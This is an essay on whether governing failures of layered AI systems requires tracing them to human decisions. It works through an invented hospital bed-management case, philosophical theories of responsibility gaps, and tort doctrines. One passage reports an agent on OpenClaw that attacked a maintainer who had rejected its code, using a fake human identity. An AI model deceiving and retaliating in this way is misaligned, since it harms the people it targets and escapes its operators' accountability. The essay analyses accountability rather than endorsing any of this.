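# Does governing AI failures require tracing them to human decisions?

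## What it means for a failure to be governable

Accountability for artificial intelligence concerns what a society does after an AI system causes or contributes to serious harm: who has to explain what happened, who pays, whether anyone deserves punishment, and what must change so that the harm does not recur. Most institutions that handle these questions, from criminal courts to medical tribunals, developed to deal with human conduct. An investigator works backwards from the harm until they find a person who chose badly or establish that nobody did. People now disagree about whether this method can work when the conduct comes from many interacting programs, and about how much would be lost without it.

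*The Smoking Gun Conundrum*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Daily AI Show, says that a society needs both technology that works and a way to deal with its failures: "Courts need defendants. Regulators need standards. Families need answers. Markets need liability." When a bridge fell or a doctor made a fatal mistake, people could usually trace the damage back to a decision. AI systems that retrain themselves, coordinate with other systems and change while in use may leave no such trail. The episode describes two responses. The first is that people and institutions must remain liable however complicated the technology becomes. The second is that such liability slowly turns into a fiction. On this view, if a death resulted from millions of machine interactions that no one wrote or understood, blaming the nearest person may satisfy the public without being true.

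Much of the conflict in the episode depends on treating liability and fault as the same thing, but a company can owe money for a death that was nobody's fault. Before choosing between the two responses, it helps to separate the things people want done after a failure and ask which of them require finding someone at fault.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a hospital short of intensive care beds uses four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction, to manage them. A forecasting agent estimates how many beds the hospital will need and which patients are likely to get worse. A planning agent turns the forecasts into proposed transfers. A checking agent compares each proposal with the hospital's safety criteria. A scheduler sets the order and timing of the moves, and rewrites its own rules based on how earlier shifts turned out. A duty manager approves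 the transfers in batches. One night the manager approves a batch, porters move a patient from intensive care to an ordinary ward, and the patient dies there.

This is a small example of a layered system, which produces outcomes through many models, agents, tools and updates, with no one overseeing every step.

### Five jobs after a failure

The patient's family will want an explanation of why the patient left intensive care, and they may need financial compensation. A regulator will want deterrence, so that this hospital and others buying similar software have a reason to be more careful. If someone behaved badly, people will want a court or tribunal to condemn it publicly and perhaps punish them. Somebody also has to prevent the same thing from happening to the next patient. Unlike deterrence, this kind of prevention need not depend on anyone's motives. Raising the threshold at which the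 checking agent blocks a transfer would protect patients even if nobody at the hospital feared a lawsuit.

A failure is governable if society can afterwards explain it, compensate for it, deter others, condemn wrongdoing and correct what went wrong, as the case requires. A pure accident, for example, calls for no condemnation.

There is good reason to think these jobs are connected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that blaming people for wrongdoing expresses victims' anger, reinforces shared norms, discourages bad behaviour and helps victims obtain compensation. If the people who design and run AI systems always have a legitimate excuse, they have less incentive to be careful and victims are less likely to be compensated. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when blame or answerability seems called for but no one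 meets the conditions for bearing it.

In practice, though, institutions often separate these jobs on purpose. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) governs how English hospitals learn from incidents that harmed patients or could have done. It excludes from that work apportioning blame, deciding whether the harm was preventable and identifying the cause of death. A coroner may establish how, when and where the patient died, the police may look for a crime, and an employer or professional regulator may consider whether someone is fit to practise. The framework tells hospitals to keep these inquiries entirely separate from the learning review. A health service can therefore try to prevent further deaths without first settling who was at fault for an earlier one. Prevention may still require information about human decisions, but a review can study what the duty manager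 saw and did without judging it.

Surveys of patients suggest that victims want several of these things at once. *Patient expectations of fair complaint handling in hospitals* summarises two such surveys. Among 491 people who had complained about their care, 90% wanted to prevent a similar incident, half wanted an apology, a quarter wanted an explanation and only 9% wanted compensation. Among 227 people who had gone to medical negligence solicitors, two thirds wanted money, but about 90% also agreed that they wanted an explanation, that they did not want it to happen to anyone else, and that they wanted the doctors to realise what they had done. People who hire a solicitor have already chosen the route that leads to payment, which probably explains the difference over money. The high figures in the second survey also come from ticking items on a prepared list, which makes it easy to agree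 with everything. Even so, money alone would leave many of these people dissatisfied.

### Accountability, and the words people confuse with it

The word "accountability" is often used as little more than praise for institutions that behave well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, to find out whether European Union bodies were really subject to it. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the actor could be the duty manager, the hospital or a software vendor, and the forum could be a court, a regulator or a professional tribunal.

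Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still be very effective at obtaining redress. On this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. The hospital could publish every message its four agents exchanged without anyone having to justify anything. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, also makes explicit the standards against which the forum judges. This is difficult in the hospital's case because it is unclear how carefully a manager ought to read a batch of transfers that three other agents have already produced and checked.

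The actor can be an organisation. Long before AI, outsiders struggled to work out what each person had contributed to a decision involving many officials, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways in which forums respond. They can hold the organisation itself to account, its head for everyone, any member for the whole, or each individual for their own contribution. Bovens considers the individual approach the most adequate morally, but it also demands the most information. A court that holds the organisation to account can largely avoid having to establish which official did what.

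For the time being, the actor that answers to the forum has to be a person or an organisation rather than one of the AI agents. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same model to AI and concludes that in too many cases people cannot question a system or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it. A planning agent built on a language model might well answer a coroner's questions fluently, but it is hard to see what consequence it would face if its answers were inadequate.

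The legal philosopher R. A. Duff supplies most of the other distinctions needed here. *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* treats responsibility as a relation in which some person or body holds someone responsible for something. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) describes two accidents. In the first, a child rushing down the hall knocks a visitor into a valuable vase, which breaks. The visitor is part of the cause but is not to blame, having had no control over the fall. In the second, a driver damages a parked car. The owner should not blame the driver straight away but can fairly demand an explanation. The driver might reply that swerving was the only way to avoid a small boy, which is a justification, or that the steering failed despite conscientious maintenance, which is an excuse. Either reply may avert blame, but both concede that the driver is the one who must answer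 for the damage.

Cause is what brought the outcome about. Fault is conduct that falls below a standard, and it can exist without causing anything. A duty manager who approves a batch of transfers unread is at fault even if every transfer is safe. Blame is the judgement that someone deserves criticism for a fault. Answerability is the obligation to give an explanation, and it comes before anyone knows whether blame is deserved. Liability, in law, is exposure to a consequence such as paying damages or suffering punishment. (Duff uses "liability" more widely, to cover moral blame as well.) The law can impose liability without fault. Duff thinks this is unjust when the consequence is a criminal conviction, because a conviction condemns the person. Paying for damage is different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* treats it as an open question whether victims,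 the whole community or those responsible should bear the costs of misfortune.

A demand for an explanation can also be a demand for causes or for reasons. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that responsibility in its most basic form is the ability to give an account of oneself in terms of reasons, and that this has value beyond helping others to assign blame. An account of how the wind pushed someone over explains the fall, but it contains none of that person's reasons. Even if a complete technical history of the four agents showed the family exactly how the patient came to be on the list, only people could tell them why the hospital thought it acceptable to run intensive care this way.

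### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the pessimistic argument goes as follows.

1. After a serious failure, society must be able to explain it, compensate victims, deter others, condemn wrongdoing and prevent a repeat.
2. Each of these requires attribution, here meaning a link from the failure to someone who answers for it.
3. Attribution requires a traceable human decision point: a moment at which an identifiable person could have made the outcome different by choosing otherwise, and which investigators can reach by following the evidence backwards.
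4. Layered AI systems destroy the trace.
5. Therefore society cannot govern the failures of layered AI systems.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) observe in *The accountability vacuum* that the usual way of finding fault assumes human agents, sequential decisions and causation that people can follow, and that AI agents violate all three assumptions. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave no actor capable of answering for a failure, however hard everyone tries.

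Step 1 is mostly a claim about what a society owes its members, but evidence still bears on it. If a country stopped condemning people for some class of accident, and accidents did not increase and victims felt no worse treated, condemnation would seem less necessary than Step 1 implies.

Because step 2 says "each", a single counterexample would refute it. A compensation fund that pays the family without determining who was responsible would be one, and so would a safety review that fixes the scheduler without naming anyone. The step looks most secure for condemnation, since condemnation has to be directed at someone in particular. Deterrence is an intermediate case, because someone has to feel the incentive, but it might be the hospital's insurer or board rather than the person who pressed the button.

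The evidence against step 3 is a working practice that makes someone answer for a failure without locating the decision behind it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* describes a small example from British food law. Prosecutors must prove that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, but they need not find the moment at which anything went wrong. The shopkeeper must then answer for the sale, and can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable precautions.

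A trace is also not enough to identify someone who can be held responsible. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a real case in which an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw attacked a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. A register of who runs which agent might have identified the operator, but it would not have explained the agent's behaviour. In the hospital, everyone knows who runs the system, but it is difficult to find out what happened inside it.

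Step 4 is the most straightforwardly empirical. We would have reason to doubt it if investigators regularly reconstructed what layered systems had done, either from an audit trail (a time-ordered record of who or what did which action) or by running the system again. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose. Du and Chen note that an operator deciding what to fix, an insurer pricing the loss, a regulator and an accused vendor all want to know which agent contributed what, and that ordinary debugging logs do not reliably establish who wrote an entry or whether any are missing. In their tool, every agent signs its messages, and the tool replays the incident with a suspected cause removed. On test incidents in which Du and Chen had assigned the responsibility themselves, it recovered the right answer exactly. That counts against the claim that layering alone destroys the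 trace. But the tool's guarantees assume that the components can be rerun exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel and that nobody steals a signing key. The hospital's scheduler would meet the first assumption only if someone had kept the version of its rules that was running that night. The best evidence for step 4 would be an incident with complete records that competent investigators still could not explain, or could explain only in terms that no court could follow. The second would be a failure of legibility, which is an outsider's ability to read and use the record.

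Another problem is that no single meaning of "decision point" obviously makes both step 3 and step 4 plausible. Medsker and Virmani insist that human choices always sit upstream of a machine's "decision": a person set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. The hospital's board could have declined to buy the scheduler, and the patient would probably not have moved that night. That choice is a human decision point as step 3 defines it, and it is easy to trace. If such remote choices count, step 4 is almost always false. A defender of the argument can reply that only a decision by someone who could have foreseen this sort of death should count. This makes step 4 plausible again, but it makes step 3 much less plausible for responses other than condemnation, because an insurer can pay the family whether or not anyone foresaw anything.

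Step 5 follows if the other steps hold without exception. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and offers a mathematical proof that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions, but the proof applies to real deployments only if they meet those conditions. Nguyen and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They hold that no effort can produce accountability while a given arrangement persists, but they allow that changing the arrangement may make it possible. The argument's conclusion is also more limited if step 2 fails for only some of the five jobs. The hospital might pay the family, explain the death and repair the scheduler even though no one could fairly be condemned. Whether the failure was then ungovernable would depend on whether anyone had done something that deserved condemnation.

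## When someone can fairly be blamed for what an AI system did

Of the five jobs, condemning someone is the most closely connected to human decisions, because it makes sense only if that person did something wrong. Since Aristotle, philosophers have recognised two main excuses for causing harm: the person did not know what they were doing, or they could not help it. These correspond to two conditions for fair blame, knowledge and control. The person must have known the relevant facts, or should have known them, and they must have been able to act differently.

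The words "should have known" matter most in large organisations, where people can often say truthfully that they did not know. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake can still be blamed for it if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Thompson is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. They usually mean that someone else set their options, and they can still be judged on how they chose among them.

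The people in the hospital meet these conditions to different degrees. The porters could have refused to move the bed, but they had no reason to doubt the instruction unless the patient was visibly getting worse. The duty manager could have rejected the batch. If the screen showed that this patient was deteriorating and the manager ignored it, the manager is to blame. If it showed forty names, all cleared by the checking agent, and the hospital allowed two minutes to read them, the manager has a good excuse. Blaming them anyway would put them in a moral crumple zone, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the position of someone blamed for an automated system they barely controlled. The engineers who built the scheduler knew that it would rewrite its rules, but not what the rules would be that night. The board members who bought it had the most control, since they could have refused the software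 or paid for more beds, but they probably understood it least.

So perhaps nobody had both control and knowledge. Philosophers disagree about whether this would leave nobody to blame, and about how much AI has to do with it.

### Machines that learn

The best-known argument that AI leaves nobody to blame comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It begins with the way people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as intended takes over control of it. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn:

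1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on rules that no person wrote and on surroundings that no person controls.
3. The makers of these machines cannot predict or control what they do in a particular case, and operators often cannot supervise them.
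4. Therefore there are machine actions for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work, so it will have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

Most of the paper's examples concern prediction and supervision. In one, a group of lifts learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. An executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it cannot predict from this what the lifts will do on a particular afternoon, and the system cannot learn without making some mistakes. Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. A hospital that had a pathologist to confirm each result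 would not need the program.

Matthias's argument is weak because it assumes that a maker can be blamed for an error only if they could have predicted that particular error. Thompson's standard requires only that they could have foreseen errors of that kind, which is easy with a system that learns by trial and error. An engineer who lets a scheduler experiment with the timing of intensive care transfers can foresee that some of the experiments will go badly.

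This does not prove that the engineer is to blame. If the scheduler helps far more patients than it harms, and the vendor tested it properly, allowing some errors may have been a reasonable risk, and nobody is at fault when a reasonable risk turns out badly. The death would then be like many accidents that involve no machine learning. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

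Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, so his conclusion covers compensation as well as blame. It is much less convincing for compensation, because compensation does not depend on fault.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI had reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they do not justify the killing, and a human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges. Sparrow asks who should stand trial.

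If the programmers warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who used it anyway accepted that risk. The more autonomous the programmers made the weapon, the less they could predict or control it, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commanding officer is more plausible, since an officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will miss and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets. He rejects blaming the machine because blaming something implies that we could punish it, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.

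Unlike Matthias, Sparrow also relies on the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He holds that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin. Occasional accidents are regrettable but do not make a weapon unacceptable. Using a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible would be unethical because it violates this requirement.

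How much this proves depends on what autonomy means. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. If autonomy means only that the machine is hard to predict, the comparison with artillery holds and the officer is responsible. If it means that the machine chooses as a soldier does, it is less clear that the machine is not to blame. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines between these two cases, and he expects even very advanced AI to be among them. The hospital's scheduler does not seem to be. Its changing rules make it hard to predict, but Sparrow would still hold the person who deployed a merely unpredictable machine responsible.

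Another of Sparrow's points does apply to the hospital. A fighter pilot may make the final decision about whether to fire but rely on software to tell friends from enemies. If the software is wrong, the pilot's approval of the shot does not settle who is to blame. The duty manager relied on the checking agent in much the same way.

### Organisations without learning machines

The problem of many hands made it hard to assign blame long before machines could learn. Thompson (1980), writing about government, rejects both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone collectively, and instead asks what each person caused and whether they have an excuse.

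A common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In an organisation this is often true, because officials are easy to replace. But if it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, so nobody can be blamed. In later work, Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more precisely. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, it might be impossible to say who caused the patient's death but easy to say who let the scheduler change its rules without a new safety test.

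The harm may still be greater than the blame people deserve for it. Suppose an engineer, a purchasing officer and the duty manager each made a small mistake, and the patient died because the mistakes coincided. Each deserves mild criticism, but even combined, that seems far too little for a death. Thompson's answer is to give named people the duty to find and correct weaknesses in the organisation. If they neglect this duty and a disaster follows, everyone will know whom to blame, however many people contributed to it. A hospital could do this before installing any agents by making one person responsible for reviewing every change to the scheduler's rules. The reviewer would need to be independent of the people whose work they check. Thompson admits this is difficult, because the people who know most about an organisation usually have friends inside it.

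Thompson also criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to blame individuals. The commission said it wanted to give a full account and draw lessons for the future, but Thompson thinks those aims were a reason to examine individual responsibility. An inquiry that avoids blame is easier to defend when another body will consider who was at fault, as happens with NHS England's learning reviews.

### Four gaps, and a person who understands both the system and their role

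Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. The problem Matthias described is a culpability gap, in which an avoidable harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor uses a diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can follow. A public accountability gap arises when a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens, which can happen for organisational as well as technical reasons. In some US states, for example, private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain errors in the software that allocated welfare benefits. An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, if the people who design or use a system do not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation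 to do so.

Finding someone to blame closes only the culpability gap. If the duty manager admits approving the batch without reading it, the family may know whom to blame but still not know why the patient was on the list.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control" to address all four gaps. One condition for this kind of control, called tracing, builds on a common idea about drunk drivers. A driver who is too drunk to control the car when it crashes is still to blame, because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. For an AI system, tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses it be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

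Someone can fairly be blamed only if they understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does. Suppose the scheduler's engineers know that it sometimes develops unsafe rules but assume the hospital will catch them. The duty manager accepts responsibility for every transfer but thinks the scheduler is more reliable than it is. No one in this case meets both requirements, though better training for the manager might fix this.

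The tracing condition is different from traceability, which means that investigators can follow the steps from an outcome back to the decisions behind it. A hospital could keep perfect logs but employ nobody who understood the scheduler, or have a well-informed manager but no logs. Failing the tracing condition does not always excuse people. If the engineers should have warned the hospital about the unsafe rules, they are to blame for saying nothing, even if it never occurred to them that the patients were partly their responsibility.

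### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think these worries rest on a confusion. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises one such argument by Daniel Tigard. If some human is responsible for what a machine did, there is no responsibility gap. If no human is responsible and the machine is not the kind of thing we can blame, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand that someone take the blame.

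This shows that no guilty person escapes blame merely because a machine was involved, but not that it is acceptable to arrange things so that nobody is guilty. A company could divide its work so finely that no employee learned enough to be at fault. Danaher discusses a related practice that Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which people hide their responsibility behind a machine. Their example is Facebook, whose advertising system had helped advertisers reach antisemitic audiences. Facebook promised to change its practices but cited the complexity of its algorithms to deny responsibility for what had already happened, even though it controlled the algorithms and made money from the advertisements.

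Simpson and Müller give a more moderate reply. They accept that AI creates some culpability gaps but deny that these are new or especially troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. We accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible and limited the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care. Engineers know the answer for a bridge, but people are still arguing about it for an AI system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users.

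In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon think the debate repeats an older one about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Not knowing who was responsible differs in practice from having given control to the wrong person. In the hospital, an investigation might solve the first problem, but the second would require changing who approves transfers.

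### Three ways to find someone responsible

One answer is to blame the people who decided to use the system. Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for its outcome. In one example, as Danaher presents it, hospital managers have to divide a budget between treatments and leave the choice to a machine. They would be responsible for a bad allocation they made themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change this.

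Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be right even if the decision that follows is wrong. Two parties in a dispute may act sensibly in choosing an arbitrator who then rules badly. That seems correct, but the managers are still responsible for choosing well. Nobody would excuse the parties if they picked an arbitrator without checking whether the person was competent. Likewise, the hospital's board is to blame if it did not find out whether the scheduler was safe, though it is not automatically to blame for every bad transfer.

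Someone might also agree to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what autonomous weapons do. This may be compatible with Sparrow's view that someone must either accept responsibility for deaths in war or be capable of bearing it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose sharing responsibility for opaque medical AI, although the more people share it, the closer the arrangement comes to the problem of many hands.

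Someone can accept responsibility for a failure without being at fault for it. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities his troops had committed in the Philippines. He was allegedly unaware of them because communications had broken down, and many people think the verdict was unjust. Someone who volunteers to take responsibility has at least consented, which makes it fairer to demand something from them. If a hospital director agrees to answer for everything the agents do, the family can expect an explanation, an apology and perhaps a resignation. But if the director took every reasonable precaution, they did nothing wrong.

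A company may also meet the conditions for blame when no single member does. The vendor's engineers might know that the scheduler could become unsafe, while the directors have the power to withdraw it. Philosophers dispute whether organisations are moral agents, but Thompson doubts that the answer matters much in practice, since the state can fine an organisation and the public can condemn it either way. Individual members still suffer the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. Christian List has suggested that some AI systems resemble group agents and could themselves bear certain forms of responsibility.

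Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation. Doing so treats an engineer who reported a problem the same as a manager who ignored the report. It also may not satisfy the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were unhappy with penalties that fell only on banks.

### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that robots will create a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves it. Part of the evidence is that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. Robots will cause more harm as they do more of the world's work, but they lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers will often not deserve it either, because by Danaher's standard a person must have intended the harm or been reckless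 or grossly negligent, not just careless. Large teams also build these systems, which reduces each member's share of the blame.

This gap matters even if Tigard is right that everyone who deserves blame gets it, because people may respond to the gap badly. Danaher worries that they will find a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that seems to let wrongdoers go free. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Some may have been angry about her death, though others may have disliked having the vans on their streets.

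The psychological evidence is stronger for punishment in general than for how people blame machines. Danaher relies on studies by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to match punishment to how serious the wrong was and how blameworthy the offender was. Even people who claim to favour deterrence often punish according to what they think the offender deserves. Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and assigned less blame when it explained what it was doing. An earlier study by Hinds and colleagues found that people held robots less responsible when they looked less human.

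These experiments challenge the idea of a retribution gap, because people who are willing to blame the machine may not look for anyone else to blame. Danaher answers that blaming the machine would only trick people into thinking they had found someone who deserved punishment. It would also give manufacturers a reason to make their robots look human, so that the robots attracted blame that the manufacturers deserved. The studies measured how people assign responsibility in work with robots, not after a death in hospital, so they give little reason to think that a grieving family would feel justice had been done if the hospital deleted the scheduler.

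Some legal scholars argue that intuitions about punishment depend on culture and can change. Danaher thinks that, if they are right, the retribution gap could help people who want the law to focus on reducing harm.

### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues in a later paper that some responsibility gaps are good. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it cannot do right by both. Holding the doctor responsible for the patient who died may add guilt and punishment to a choice that had no right answer. The doctor could pass the choice to someone else, but that person would then carry the same burden. A machine would not suffer from making the choice, so delegating it to a machine spares everyone that burden, provided that we do not then trace the responsibility back to a human.

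Danaher limits this argument to reliable systems and truly tragic choices, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral judgements. One objection is that organisations will describe ordinary negligence as tragedy. Danaher accepts that some will try and says we should do our best to prevent it.

In the hospital case, investigators would need a fairly detailed record of why the scheduler moved the patient. Perhaps two patients needed the same bed and the scheduler chose between them as well as anyone could have. It might instead have relied on an out-of-date forecast, which would make the death the result of a mistake rather than a tragic choice. Or the choice might have been unavoidable that night only because the board had closed beds to save money. The argument for leaving a gap open applies to the first case, so investigators would have to be able to tell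 it apart from the other two.

### How much of the trace blame needs

Step 3 of the pessimistic argument is that attribution requires a human decision point that investigators can reach by working backwards from the harm. Blame does require a human decision. Someone must have made a choice, or failed to make one, when they had enough control and knew or should have known enough to do better. But investigators do not always have to find that decision by starting from the harm.

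Suppose the board installed the scheduler knowing that nobody had tested it on intensive care patients. The board was reckless when it approved the purchase, whether or not anyone later died. Minutes, emails and test reports could prove this even if nobody discovers which rule put the patient on the list. Blaming the board for the death requires more, because the scheduler must have contributed to it. Investigators might show that the transfer came from the scheduler and that staff following the hospital's old procedure would have kept the patient where they were. They would not need to explain every message between the agents. If they cannot rule out that staff would have moved the patient anyway, it is still fair to blame the board for taking the risk.

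A broken trace therefore makes it harder to judge the people closest to the event than to judge the board. The board can be judged mainly on what it knew months earlier, but judging the duty manager requires knowing what was on the screen that night and how long the manager had to read it. Without a record of those things, nobody can fairly say whether approving the batch was careless.

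## Legal liability without a traced decision

The family's claim for compensation depends much less on what the duty manager saw. People have sued hospitals, railways and factories for well over a century without knowing exactly what happened inside them, and courts have developed several rules that let a claimant win without identifying the decision that caused the harm. Each rule removes a different thing the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

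### Suing a hospital without knowing who went wrong

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the duty manager carelessly approved the batch, the hospital owes the family money. The family need not identify the careless employee, as long as it must have been one of them. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health*, a 1951 English case, a man was treated in hospital for two stiff fingers and left with a useless hand. He could not tell whether a surgeon, a junior doctor or a nurse had made the mistake. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable for all of them and expected it to explain how the injury could have happened without negligence, which it could not do.

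Vicarious liability still requires a negligent employee. The scheduler is not an employee, and the law does not treat software as capable of negligence. If the manager and everyone else took reasonable care, the hospital is not vicariously liable. The family would have to argue that the hospital itself was negligent, perhaps because it bought a scheduler that nobody had tested.

*Cassidy* also relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man walking past, and nobody could say why. The court reasoned that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. The warehouse owner controlled the barrel, so the owner had to show that nobody had been careless.

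The transfer out of intensive care might by itself be evidence of carelessness in this way, but the death that followed is not, because very ill patients often die despite excellent care. If the hospital's own criteria prohibited moving anyone in this patient's condition, a court could infer that someone had been careless in letting the transfer happen. The inference is weaker if the patient met the criteria and the scheduler ranked them badly. Judges know roughly how often barrels fall from well-run warehouses, but nobody has much experience of how often four interacting agents produce a bad transfer in a careful hospital.

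The rule also assumes that the defendant controlled whatever went wrong, though courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the Supreme Court of California required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. A court could in principle require the same of the hospital and its four software vendors. That would extend *Ybarra* considerably, because the doctors and nurses had all been looking after Ybarra, while the vendors may never have dealt with the hospital's patient.

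Joint and several liability addresses the next difficulty, dividing the damages among defendants. When several defendants are liable for the same harm, the claimant can collect the whole amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards the family £600,000 and finds the hospital and two vendors liable. The family can collect all of it from the hospital, which can then seek contributions from the vendors. If one vendor is bankrupt, the other defendants bear its share. Somebody may still have to work out how much each agent contributed, but the companies can do that among themselves after the family has been paid, or avoid it by agreeing on shares when they sign their contracts.

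### Blaming the software

Companies have sometimes tried to avoid these rules by treating the software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying their tickets, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

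Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal did not identify anyone who wrote, configured or failed to test the chatbot, and Air Canada did not say what kind of system it was. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

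The tribunal found the airline itself negligent. It could infer a lack of care from the wrong answer because the right answer was on the airline's own website. There is no published right answer for which patient should leave a crowded intensive care unit. Decisions of a small claims tribunal also do not bind other courts.

The tribunal's response to missing evidence may matter more for the hospital. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. Lawyers call this assumption an adverse inference. A court could draw one against a vendor that had the scheduler's records and did not produce them.

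California has written a version of the *Moffatt* rule into law. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Since 1 January 2026, the section has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The section makes no one newly liable, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In a Californian version of the hospital case, the vendor could not argue that it was not responsible because the scheduler rewrote its own rules, but it might still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen a rule like this one. The two arguments rest on much the same facts, so the law's effect will depend on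 how strictly judges separate them. If judges ask whether the vendor could have foreseen unsafe rules in general, the foreseeability argument will rarely succeed.

### Europe's strict liability for software

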